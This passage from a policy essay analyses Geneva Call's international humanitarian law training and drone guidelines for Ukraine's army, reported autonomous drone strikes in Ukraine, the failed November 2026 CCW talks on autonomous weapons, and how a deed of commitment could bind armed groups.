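One such unit, the Georgian National Legion, signed a unilateral declaration in Kyiv on 30 June 2022, promising to let humanitarian aid through. Geneva Call (2022) committed to closely monitoring whether it kept that promise. i24NEWS's *Georgian fighters in Ukraine wrestle with int'l humanitarian law* (2022) describes the Legion's commander listening intently to a talk on international humanitarian law that day.

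The Ukrainian army has since taken control of the volunteer units, according to Swissinfo's *How Ukraine's army is learning to protect civilians*. By 2025 Geneva Call was concentrating on 16 army units under an agreement with the defence ministry. On its Ukraine page, Geneva Call describes the training as preventive and says it does not investigate or publicise possible violations. Investigation and publicity are among its usual tools, and armed groups that sign the mine deed accept both.

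At the time of Swissinfo's article, the training had reached about 5,000 fighters, including drone pilots. All the trainers have military backgrounds, and some left the army because they were wounded in this war. That should help, since soldiers tend to distrust legal advisers who have never fought. Trainees work through scenarios, such as whom to treat first when they find wounded Russians and Ukrainians together. They can continue training on an app that works offline, which is useful because commanders are reluctant to release men from the front for a course.

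Drones became central to this work as their use in the fighting grew. Harald Mundt, Geneva Call's security officer in Ukraine, told Swissinfo that drones caused less than 10% of battlefield damage in early 2022 and now cause between 60% and 80%. Geneva Call therefore approached the command of the Unmanned Systems Forces, the branch of the Ukrainian military that specialises in drones. Two of the four people who wrote Geneva Call's *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law* were officers in the command's legal department. The first-named author, the law professor Oksana Senatorova, had been Geneva Call's legal and policy adviser when she and Maryna Yarkovenko prepared a 2023 workshop for journalists, *The Role of the Media in Promoting Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*.

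The stated reason the army needed the guidelines is that existing treaties do not deal explicitly with autonomy in drones or with how operators, commanders and manufacturers share responsibility. Without clear rules, soldiers might break the law and damage the reputation of the army and the country.

### What crews must do and what they are advised to do

The guidelines cover every kind of drone and have a separate chapter on autonomous ones. They define an autonomous unmanned system as one that, once activated, can detect, identify, select and attack targets "without further human intervention", within preset limits. This is close to the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon system.

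The chapter's first rule is hard to reconcile with that definition. It requires meaningful human control over decisions to attack, including both the choice of target and the timing. Under this disputed standard, a person must be able to understand, direct and stop a weapon's use of force. Read literally, the rule would forbid crews to use any system that fits the definition, because such a system makes both choices itself. But later clauses deal with where crews may use these systems, so the drafters cannot have intended a complete ban.

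The guidelines may mean that a person can exercise control in advance, by setting the search area, time limit and type of target, or that someone has to watch the drone and be able to stop it. The second reading fits the rest of the chapter better, but a commander who preferred the first could argue for it.

| Subject | What the guidelines ask | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | A person controls the choice of target and the moment of attack | Must |
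| Populated areas | No autonomous systems in densely populated areas, except in "imperative military necessity" | Must, with an exception |
| Reconnaissance | Extra checks on the target before use | Must |
| Civilian presence | Use only where the level is known, monitoring is continuous and a person can intervene | Recommended |
| Review before combat | Technical certification, legal review and a test of the emergency shutdown | Recommended |
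| Operators | Special training in the law, ethics and safe operation | Should |
| Loss of contact | The system returns to base, shuts down or neutralises itself | Should |
| Mission logs | Date, place, target, munitions, results and the legal reasons for the attack | Recommended in one clause, a plain instruction in others |

The guidelines are advice, even where they use the word "must". The drafters recommend that soldiers study and use them, but a crew that ignored them would be disobeying an order only if its commander had turned them into orders. Several clauses restate existing law, which binds the crew anyway. A pilot who sees that his target is civilian has to break off the attack even if no commander has ordered him to follow the guidelines.

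The guidelines recommend a legal review that Ukraine is already obliged to carry out. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty, as Ukraine has, to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful to use.

The rule on populated areas is the strictest limit on where crews may use autonomous drones, but it has a wide exception for imperative necessity. The guidelines' example is defence against attacks. That makes sense for a drone that intercepts missiles over a city, but Ukraine has been defending itself against attacks every day since 2022, and a commander could stretch the phrase to cover most of what his unit does.

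The clause on civilians has a different weakness. It calls for their presence to be "known", but not for them to be absent. A crew that knew forty people were in a market would satisfy the wording, though it would still have to respect proportionality. The ICRC takes a stricter position on this and also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the guidelines do not include.

The safe mode would be a valuable protection for a drone that normally stays in contact with its operator. It makes little sense for a drone built to fly without a link, because that drone would never attack if losing contact made it return home.

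### One mission through the checklist

The guidelines end with a checklist for each flight. Suppose a Ukrainian crew wants to destroy a Russian lorry carrying ammunition into a front-line village where some residents remain. The crew may not launch until it has confirmed every point or obtained a superior commander's authorisation.

A unit using a piloted drone can follow the guidelines when it attacks a lorry. Headquarters describes the lorry, gives its coordinates and states the military advantage it expects. Where feasible, it confirms the target from two independent sources, such as a reconnaissance flight and an intercepted radio call. Staff look for homes or a clinic within the strike radius, judge whether the likely civilian harm would be excessive and choose a small charge. The crew then tests the drone and activates its emergency modes. In flight, the pilot identifies the lorry again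 and calls off the attack if there is any doubt about the target or whether civilians are present. Afterwards, the crew stores the video and reports the result, including possible civilian losses.

Suppose the crew sends a drone that searches the village road for lorries by itself, without a radio link. Headquarters can specify only a type of vehicle and a stretch of road, since it cannot give coordinates for a lorry the drone has yet to find. No second source can confirm what an unknown vehicle is carrying. Staff would have to check every house along that road and weigh the harm from every strike the drone might make. They could perhaps do this for a closed military road, but hardly for a village where people still live.

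Before launch, the crew has to confirm that "the operator retains final decision on engagement". However carefully the crew plans, it cannot confirm this with this drone, because the drone makes that decision.

Once the drone is in the air, its software can compare the lorry with its target profile again, but the checklist also calls for a fresh judgement of proportionality. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, writing in Asia Times, argue that this judgement depends on context and that militaries cannot delegate it to even the most accurate machines. A second drone could watch for residents, but the crew would have no way to recall the first one. The crew would also have no video feed to store, and the explosion would probably destroy anything recorded on board.

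A radio link would solve part of the problem. If the drone found a lorry and waited for the operator's approval, he would keep the final decision, but the drone would no longer be autonomous as the guidelines define it. If it attacked unless he objected, he would have a veto, which a generous reader might count as the final decision. Both arrangements need a working link, and jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy. A drone that locks on to a lorry the pilot has chosen comes closer to meeting the guidelines, falling short only if the link fails in the last seconds and a child runs into the road.

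The checklist sets no conditions for the superior commander's authorisation, so under its terms he could approve a flight that fails the point on human control. He would remain criminally responsible for an unlawful order, but because one officer can waive the safeguard, it will be weakest when he most wants the target destroyed.

### How many people the guidelines reached

Geneva Call estimates that the guidance reached 8,950 people in 2025. Its annual report variously calls them "drone operators", "people" and "personnel", so the total may include commanders and staff who never fly a drone. The report also mentions a potential reach of more than 100,000 if the guidance spreads further.

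The army distributed the guidelines to its units and built them into training modules, so some of the 8,950 presumably studied the text in a course while others only received it. Like Geneva Call's training totals, the figure does not measure conduct. The guidelines cite a German court judgment of July 2025, so they must have been in use for less than six months of that year.

Geneva Call offers much less evidence of effect. Citing follow-up conversations and its own monitoring data, it reports that soldiers recalled the rules and applied them in operations. It calls these "early signs of positive change" and acknowledges that heavy fighting limits its monitoring. The claim concerns its training in general, not the drone guidelines specifically. Geneva Call cites no outside evaluation of either.

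Researchers could feasibly evaluate the training by comparing strikes by the 16 units with those by similar units that had no training, and by counting how often pilots broke off attacks when civilians appeared. The Ukrainian army apparently keeps the records this would require, though armed groups seldom do.

### Strike video as evidence

Swissinfo reports that when a Ukrainian pilot hits a target, the drone's camera records the entire approach and the video goes into a central database. The video is useful evidence because the law judges an attacker by what he could have known beforehand. Investigators can see in it much of what the pilot saw, such as whether a man on a bicycle was carrying a rifle, and whether there was time to turn away. After an artillery strike, they usually have to reconstruct what the attacker could have known from maps and memories.

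Mission logs can record details the video doesn't show, such as the unit, the order and the reasons for treating the target as lawful. Under the law the guidelines summarise, a commander is liable if he should have known of violations and did nothing. He would find it hard to claim ignorance if a month of videos showed the same unlawful practice.

Video deters pilots only if they expect someone to review it, and outsiders would need the military's cooperation to see it. A good camera also doesn't protect civilians from a pilot who means to kill them. The UN human rights office's bulletin *Deadly drones* (2025), with data to April 2025, found that new targeting technology had made short-range drones more precise without making civilians safer. By then these drones had killed 395 civilians and injured 2,635, according to UN News (2025). Russian attacks caused 89% of the casualties, and the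 rest occurred in territory Russia occupied.

The finding is therefore mainly about Russian pilots, and it predates the guidelines, so it does not show that Geneva Call's training failed. It does show that precision alone does not protect civilians. When a drone struck a minibus in Kostiantynivka in June 2025 and killed its 65-year-old driver, greater accuracy would not have prevented the strike.

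Civilian casualties have since risen further. Short-range drones killed 111 civilians and wounded 710 in July 2026, the most the UN has recorded in one month, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026). That was about 27% of all civilian casualties that month.

### Autonomous drones on both sides

Most AI in both armies' drones still works only in the final stage of an attack, after a pilot has picked the target. The Bumblebee, made by a venture backed by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, can hit the target its pilot chose even if it loses contact with the pilot. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* adds that Ukrainian start-ups sell modules with similar capabilities that soldiers can attach to cheap drones.

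Ukraine may have gone further as early as 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist in June 2026 that drones in a "Terminator Mode" had killed Russian soldiers on the front line. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar. According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, he said the drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video, and that "Everything it sees will be killed". The company has not repeated the test.

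Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the story, and the drones transmitted nothing that could confirm it. If his account is accurate, the test would have failed almost every point on the later checklist. He says the drones attacked whatever they found, so a wounded soldier or one with his hands up would have had no protection. The guidelines also advise crews to use a drone, where feasible, to give instructions to soldiers who want to surrender, which a crew cannot do through a drone it has no connection to.

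The first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind occurred on 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and choose its exact target there, most likely the propane tanks. It hit a wall on the way in and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men.

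The evidence for autonomy is fairly strong, although it comes mostly from Ukrainian officials. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drone flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. One was unencrypted, so they could examine the terrain images it used for navigation and the code showing which objects it had learned to attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model.

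People still made the worst decision in this attack when they chose a petrol station, normally a civilian object, as the target before launch. Air defence officials in the city say Russia has been aiming its test flights at petrol stations as well as military recruitment centres. If the station had no military use, applying the guidelines' first question, whether the target is a clearly defined military objective, would have been enough to stop the flight. The case also suggests that software may have to serve as evidence for autonomous weapons, as strike video does for piloted ones, and encrypting the software would take that evidence away.

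Ukraine is testing such weapons too. Mykhailo Fedorov, who called for the volunteer IT army in 2022, later spent six months as defence minister. After his dismissal, he described a drone that chooses targets without a radio link to a pilot. Kramer (2026) reports in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* that the military has tried it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but has not mass-produced it. Meduza knew of no deaths from those tests.

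Other uses raise fewer concerns. In June 2026 Fedorov announced that an interceptor had destroyed a Russian Shahed attack drone over Kharkiv region, with 95% of the process from launch to impact automated. The headline of Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) indicates that the operator had to click only once. The target was a weapon in flight, so there was little risk of mistaking a civilian for it, though debris could still have hurt people below.

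Both armies have strong reasons to continue, since autonomy helps drones overcome jamming and pilots have become prime targets. Some experts also argue that a weapon that can check its target before striking is safer than an unguided shell. That is a fair point when the alternative is artillery, but an autonomous drone often replaces a piloted one, and civilians then lose the person who might have turned it away. The ICRC warned in March 2026 that armies were loosening their limits on where they use autonomous weapons and what they target with them.

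Ukraine has a rule that is stricter than Geneva Call's guidelines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, the rule bans drones from targeting people fully autonomously in the final stage of an attack. Officials and defence companies have been discussing whether to relax the ban.

### What the Ukrainian army has that armed groups lack

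The guidelines assume that a crew can consult a legal adviser and report a suspected crime to law enforcement, and that war crimes are punishable under Ukraine's criminal code. Operational planners are also supposed to consult a digital map of cultural sites in Delta, the army's battlefield information system. Few armed groups have even half of this. That alone makes it doubtful that a similar text could bind one, and most groups would need outside monitors in place of courts and lawyers.

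Ukraine's government also has an unusually good reason to cooperate because it wants to join the European Union and NATO. Swissinfo reports that this makes it particularly keen to ensure respect for the law. Some armed groups want recognition just as badly, but they have no prospect of a similar membership. Ukraine's incentives have not prevented every abuse. In October 2022 a UN commission of inquiry found violations by Russian forces and, in some cases, by Ukrainian troops.

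Russia's army has not adopted the guidelines, so they do not directly protect civilians in places like Zaporizhzhia. They may also become harder to justify in Ukraine if Russian autonomous drones prove effective. Much of the text is only advice, which a government under attack can change at any time.

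## The treaty talks on autonomous weapons and what a treaty would mean for armed groups

A treaty on autonomous weapon systems would be harder to abandon than Geneva Call's drone guidelines, and it would hold both armies in a war to the same rules if both states had joined. States have been discussing one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but in November 2026 they again failed to agree to negotiate it. Armed groups could not join, but the treaty could still affect which weapons reach them and what happens to fighters who use them.

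The talks have moved slowly. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016, before the CCW's members set up a formal expert group. At the review conference of December 2021, the ICRC pressed for treaty negotiations, but states agreed only to keep talking, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021). In 2023 states gave the group its first three-year mandate and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The group took longer, and Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that it was by then working on a non-binding text that might lead to negotiations. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair says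 in a United Nations transcript. Some governments had also opened a second discussion in New York in 2025, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026).

### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set a year-end deadline for starting negotiations, and Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) puts the CCW's membership at 128 states, any one of which can block a decision.

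Support for binding rules was broad. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count from the middle of the week. Press reports of nearly 100 countries may rely on the same count. If all 98 states belong to the CCW, they make up about three quarters of its members.

Russia, the United States and Israel were among the opponents. Yet a year earlier, in *Statement by Russia*, Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov (2025) had declared an "unwavering commitment" to the CCW and called for more states to join it and carry out its protocols in good faith. Russia has argued for years that existing IHL covers autonomous weapons. At the conference, its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

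The United States has also long maintained that existing law is enough and preferred non-binding principles. It now has a stronger reason to resist limits. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that the US government vowed in its 2025 National Security Strategy that America would dominate autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon followed in January 2026 with a plan to speed up its use of AI.

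The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* summarises the military case for these weapons as faster reactions than a person's, fewer human errors and less danger to soldiers. Speed is an advantage against an incoming missile, but it is a much weaker argument for letting a drone choose which people to kill on a road, where an extra minute of watching may show that they are civilians.

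*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgement of who was to blame is partisan, but he followed the text closely as it changed.

| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
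| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
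| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 version. By Løvold's account, Russia was the last to hold out, while the United States had helped weaken earlier drafts. The final text asks states to produce the instrument by 2028 but does not specify whether it will be binding. States could still adopt it as a protocol to the CCW, but only if none of them objects.

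The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also praised it but acknowledged that it could be seen as falling short. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

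The Swiss have a point, since states must now draft something by a set date. But the countries that removed the word "negotiate" will still have a veto in 2028, and nothing in the outcome gives them a reason to use it differently.

### The ICRC's proposal

The ICRC wants states to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, which diplomats call a two-tier approach. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, which the ICRC published in June 2026 to influence the conference, supports a ban on unpredictable weapons and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on their types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of their use. The expert group's chair had already drafted a similar text.

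A drone that patrols a road looking for fighters would fall under the prohibition, however accurate its software is. A drone that spends an hour searching empty desert for tanks might be lawful, but one that looks for lorries near a market would probably violate the restrictions.

The ICRC is best known for private talks, but it can also campaign for a treaty because its confidentiality covers what it learns about a party's conduct, not its opinion of a weapon. In 1994 it publicly called for a ban on anti-personnel mines, three years before states agreed to one.

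Its main legal reason is that IHL already restricts autonomous weapons but "does not provide all the answers". In dialogue with an armed group, a delegate who tells a commander not to kill prisoners can cite Common Article 3, which nobody seriously disputes. If he tells the same commander that a drone must never choose a human target, he can cite the general rules on distinction and precaution, but the specific ban is only what the ICRC thinks the law should be. The commander may answer that several governments disagree. A treaty would give the delegate an agreed rule to discuss.

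The ICRC also expects the weapons to spread, and says armed groups and criminal organisations will be among those who use them unlawfully. It argues that clear rules would help manufacturers too, by sparing them costly redesigns and holding companies in different countries to the same standard.

The ICRC paper cites blinding lasers, which a 1995 CCW protocol banned before their use became widespread, as proof that early action works. The comparison is weaker than the ICRC makes it sound, because no army relied on blinding lasers, whereas the paper describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality". Mines are a closer precedent, because armies had laid millions of them over decades before most states gave them up. That ban still did some good, even though it came late.

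### Whether a treaty can bind a group directly

Unlike most arms control treaties, the CCW has a clause that addresses armed groups. The convention originally applied mainly to wars between states, but in 2001 its members amended Article 1 to cover internal armed conflicts as well. Under the amended article, "each party to the conflict shall be bound" by the convention's prohibitions and restrictions. This includes rebel movements, even though they have not signed the convention.

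That clause covers only wars on the territory of a CCW member, and not every member has accepted the amendment. Sudan, for example, signed the convention in 1981 but had not ratified it when its present war began, so a new protocol would not have bound the Rapid Support Forces by this route. The clause also excludes violence below the threshold of armed conflict, including much of the cartel violence in Mexico.

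The same article also lets any protocol adopted after 1 January 2002 apply, exclude or modify the extension to civil wars. Whoever drafts the instrument due in 2028 could therefore leave armed groups out of it in a single sentence. A government fighting rebels might want this exclusion, because the extension also binds its own army in that fight. If the instrument is non-binding, Article 1 will not apply to it.

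Løvold thinks serious states should now seek a treaty outside the CCW. States did this for landmines. After the CCW tightened its rules on mines in 1996 without banning them, Canada invited willing governments to separate negotiations, where no single country could veto the result. They adopted the Mine Ban Treaty the following year without the United States, Russia or China. But that treaty puts its duties on "each State Party" and has nothing like the clause on armed groups in the CCW's amended Article 1. Campaigners who leave the CCW to escape the Russian veto would lose that clause unless they wrote a similar one into the new treaty.

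States could fairly easily mention armed groups in a treaty on autonomous weapons. The preamble to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states also negotiated outside the CCW, says that armed groups must not be permitted to do what the treaty forbids its members to do. A preamble creates no duty by itself, but this one shows that governments can mention armed groups in a weapons ban without treating them as equals. Even a mention in a preamble would help a delegate talking to an armed group's commander.

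### Prosecution

When a treaty does not bind an armed group, it can still oblige states to punish people who supply or use the weapon. Article 9 of the Mine Ban Treaty requires member states to make the banned activities a crime for anyone under their jurisdiction or on territory they control. A rebel who lays a mine in Colombia is therefore breaking Colombian law, regardless of what his group has signed.

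This probably deters few fighters, since a government can already imprison them for taking up arms. It should have more effect on people who live ordinary lives elsewhere and have something to lose. If a country joined a treaty on autonomous weapons with a clause like Article 9, a volunteer there who wrote targeting software for a distant war could be prosecuted at home. Prosecutors would still have to show that he knew what the software was for, which would be hard if he had released it publicly for use on any drone.

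International courts are slower. In 2017, 22 years after blinding lasers were banned, the members of the International Criminal Court agreed to make using them a war crime. The change covers civil wars as well as wars between states, but only for countries that accept it. The court's list of war crimes still doesn't include using anti-personnel mines, although a fighter who uses them against civilians can be charged with attacking civilians.

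### What the Mine Ban Treaty did to supply

The Mine Ban Treaty probably affected armed groups most by limiting their supply of mines. It forbids members to transfer anti-personnel mines "to anyone", or to help "anyone" do what the treaty bans, which covers rebels as well as governments. In 2006, UN experts alleged that Ethiopia, a member state, had sent mines to Puntland, which would have breached the treaty.

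More than fifty states once made anti-personnel mines. In recent years, Landmine Monitor has listed only about a dozen that still make them or reserve the right to. Treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the open trade in them has almost ended since the late 1990s. Some of this happened outside the treaty. The United States, which never joined, stopped exporting the mines in 1992.

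Every mine destroyed in a government depot is one that rebels cannot capture, buy from a corrupt officer or receive from a friendly state.

The treaty made factory-made mines scarce, but armed groups that badly wanted mines learned to make their own. Guerrillas in Colombia used containers, batteries and home-made explosive, and resistance groups in Myanmar make them in workshops. By the late 2010s, improvised mines, mostly made by armed groups, were causing the largest share of the casualties that Landmine Monitor recorded. Gleditsch and colleagues found that the treaty's effect on governments is also in some doubt.

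The two kinds of mine have rough equivalents among drones. A long-range military drone that finds its own targets resembles the factory-made mine, because it comes from a state or a large company and needs parts and technicians. A ban on transfers could keep it from groups such as the Rapid Support Forces, provided their sponsors joined the treaty and obeyed it. A hobby drone with downloaded software resembles the improvised mine. Controls on supply would do little about it, because a group can copy the software as often as it likes, and the shortage that raised the price of factory-made mines would never occur.

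Still, most armed groups are not known to have such software yet. If a treaty led armies and their suppliers not to develop drones that hunt people, there would be less of the software to leak and fewer trained people to carry it from one war to the next.

### Custom and stigma

A treaty can also influence states and groups outside it by changing what counts as normal. If enough states accept its rules as law, the rules can become customary law and bind armed groups too.

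The ban on anti-personnel mines has been slow to become customary law. In 2005, when more than 140 states had joined the Mine Ban Treaty, the ICRC published a large study of customary law and found no such ban, because important military powers had kept the right to use these mines. It concluded only that anyone who lays them must take particular care to limit their indiscriminate effects. The 98 states that favour rules on autonomous weapons would face the same difficulty as long as the United States and Russia openly disagree.

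Stigma does not require such an agreement. Selling mines became embarrassing for the United States even though it had not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and rebel leaders who wanted recognition signed Geneva Call's deed of commitment partly because most of the world had condemned the weapon. Photographs of farmers and children who had lost legs to mines years after a war did much to create this stigma.

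Nothing comparable exists for autonomous weapons. The wounds from a drone that selects its own target look much like those from an attack by a pilot. Governments have also disapproved selectively. Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that many have "quietly tolerated" Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its defence against Russia. Their sympathy is understandable, but a commander in Mali or Myanmar may think his own cause is just as good.

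There may still be time for a stigma against autonomous weapons to form. Activists cited by ABC News say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used. The longer states wait, the more armies will have such weapons, and armies seldom help to condemn weapons they rely on.

### States that left the Mine Ban Treaty

The stigma against anti-personnel mines, the best example of a weapons stigma, is now weakening. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Each borders Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid mines across much of Ukraine. Their governments argued that they could not safely give up a defensive weapon that their likely attacker was using freely.

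Ukraine's position is more awkward because, under the treaty, a member's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is fighting a war. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and its defenders object that a rule states can suspend in wartime is hardly a ban. The trade in mines had also resumed in a small way in late 2024, when the United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was still bound by the treaty.

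About 160 states remain members. But the departures came as governments were deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons too, and Swissinfo suggested in September 2026 that opening talks on them would have signalled that such agreements were still possible.

There is no public sign so far that any armed group has renounced its deed of commitment because of the withdrawals. This is not very surprising, since the signatories are far from the Baltic and most were never following their own government's example. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front wrote the ban into its code of conduct and a peace agreement, neither of which depends on what Finland does. The withdrawals are also recent, and a group that quietly resumed laying mines might not give a reason.

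The damage is more likely to appear when Geneva Call approaches new groups. Its staff could once tell a rebel leader that giving up mines would mean joining nearly all of Europe. He can now reply that five European democracies took the weapon back when they felt threatened, and that he is under attack today. This weakens one of Geneva Call's better arguments, though it can still appeal to his interest in keeping his own people safe, which persuaded Murad in Mindanao.

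The withdrawals are also a warning for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Several of the states that left had sincerely supported humanitarian law for decades, and they left without having been attacked. A treaty limiting a weapon that armies consider decisive would have to keep its members despite the same fear, and those members would know that a neighbour could switch its drones to autonomous targeting by changing the software.

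### Whether a ban would favour the groups that ignore it

Critics of a ban raise the serious objection that law-abiding governments would give up autonomous weapons while armed groups kept acquiring them. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, has made a similar point about hostile states. He called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", the game theory term for when each side would gain if both held back, but neither dares to do so alone.

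The dilemma is in one way worse with armed groups. Two states can sign the same treaty and watch each other, but an armed group cannot sign and has no declared arsenal to inspect. Suppose a group jams an army's radio links and releases autonomous drones that attack anyone in uniform. If a treaty allowed the army to respond only with remotely piloted drones, it would lose them to the jamming. Its commander would have good reason to ask why he must accept more casualties than the enemy.

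How much the army would give up depends on what the treaty bans. Under the ICRC's proposal, it could keep autonomous interceptors, which are its best protection against a swarm, and systems that attack military vehicles away from civilians. It could also keep AI that follows a target a pilot has already chosen, which deals with much of the jamming problem. It would lose drones that search for people by themselves, which are useful against fighters on foot, but this is a far smaller loss than giving up military AI.

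Armies also accept many limits that their opponents ignore. IHL does not allow soldiers to shoot prisoners even if rebels do, and states follow such rules partly for their own reasons, such as discipline and public support. Since an army usually fights among people whose government it serves, a drone that kills the wrong villagers may harm the army more than hitting the right target would have helped it.

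Colombia has tested a one-sided ban. It joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2000 and had destroyed its stockpile by 2004, apart from a small number of mines kept for training, while the FARC went on laying mines on a large scale. Soldiers and police made up more than half of the country's recorded mine casualties. The army still drove the FARC back during those years, and the group made peace in 2016, so giving up mines evidently did not lose the government the war. But the government had aircraft, American help and many more troops. A poorer army, such as Mali's, might not have those advantages against a group with good drones.

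The objection also assumes that armed groups will obtain the weapon whatever states do. That was largely true of home-made mines. It is less certain for autonomous drones, because much of the work is being done in state programmes and in companies that sell to armies. A ban would at least slow the spread of drones from these sources. The commander could still complain that his enemy has promised nothing, and a treaty among states cannot obtain that promise.

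## What a deed of commitment on autonomous weapons would have to contain

An armed group could make a promise in a deed of commitment that it cannot make in a treaty, but nobody appears to have published a draft deed for autonomous weapons. Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* lists five deeds so far, covering mines, children, sexual violence, health care and starvation. The newest dates from 2021.

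In its report for 2025, Geneva Call promises to keep up with changes in warfare, including "the use of autonomous weapons systems and artificial intelligence". The promise is only part of a sentence in a 25-year retrospective, and Geneva Call does not say whether it is considering a new deed.

Geneva Call has addressed related weapons before. At the World Humanitarian Summit in 2016, it undertook to encourage armed groups not to use explosive weapons in densely populated areas, according to Agenda for Humanity, a website that records the summit's pledges. Some years later, *Humanitarian Concerns raised by the Use of Armed Drones*, by Krähenmann and Dvaladze, called on all parties to spell out their policies on drones, including how they estimate civilian harm, and said Geneva Call was willing to help armed groups reduce that harm. But the paper described drones as remotely piloted aircraft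 and did not discuss autonomy.

### An invented group and three pledges

A worked example can show what a deed would need. The armed group in it, and every number about the group, is invented.

The group governs three market towns and the roads between them. It has 200 armed drones, each of which can attack only once because it crashes into its target. Pilots steer 160 of them by radio. A pilot can steer the other 40 the same way or let their onboard software search an area and attack whatever matches its target profile. The government's army has jets and jammers. The group wants recognition as a regional authority, which gives it a reason to sign.

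Much of the deed could follow the one on mines, including its orders to commanders, visits by inspectors and publicity for breaches. The promises would need new wording, and the ICRC's proposals to states supply most of their content.

| Subject | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| People | We will not use a weapon that chooses by itself to attack people, whether they are on foot or on a bicycle or motorbike. |
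| Place and time | We will let drones choose their own targets only among military vehicles and equipment, in areas without civilians, and at times and places that we have written down beforehand. |
| Approval and records | Everywhere else, one of our members will approve each target before the attack. We will keep a record of every drone attack for five years. |

The words "everywhere else" are necessary because a drone that waits for approval of each target is no longer autonomous. If the group promised approval for every attack, the limits on place and time would have nothing to regulate. Such a deed would be simpler and stricter, but this group would be less likely to sign it.

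If the group agreed not to use autonomous drones against people, it could no longer use drones to attack foot soldiers when the army jammed its radio links. It could still attack them with piloted drones wherever the links worked. Its own fighters would also be somewhat safer, because they, the soldiers and local farmers may look much alike on a drone's camera. A delegate could cite the ICRC's warning that releasing many drones that cannot recognise a wounded or surrendering person may violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

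Mentioning motorbikes closes a loophole, since a drone that targets motorbikes is in practice targeting their riders. The wording doesn't give the driver of an army lorry the same protection, because it treats the lorry as the target.

Only the group's pilots and technicians would be sure to know of a breach. A survivor who sees a drone dive at him cannot tell whether anyone is steering it. An inspector with access to the drone's software might find "person" in its list of targets, but a technician could delete the entry and reload the software within minutes of hearing about the visit.

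Limits on where and when a weapon may operate have old precedents. The Hague Convention of 1907 on sea mines required drifting mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them. Battery life sets a similar time limit on small drones, unless they land and wait for a target.

The main drawback for the group is the loss of secrecy. If it published its map, the army would know where to expect the drones, and if it gave Geneva Call a copy, the staff there would be carrying a military secret. The group could instead keep the map and give Geneva Call only its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Any change to the map would change the code, so the group could not redraw a boundary undetected after a bad strike. But civilians would still need a warning to stay away, and the army would probably hear of it.

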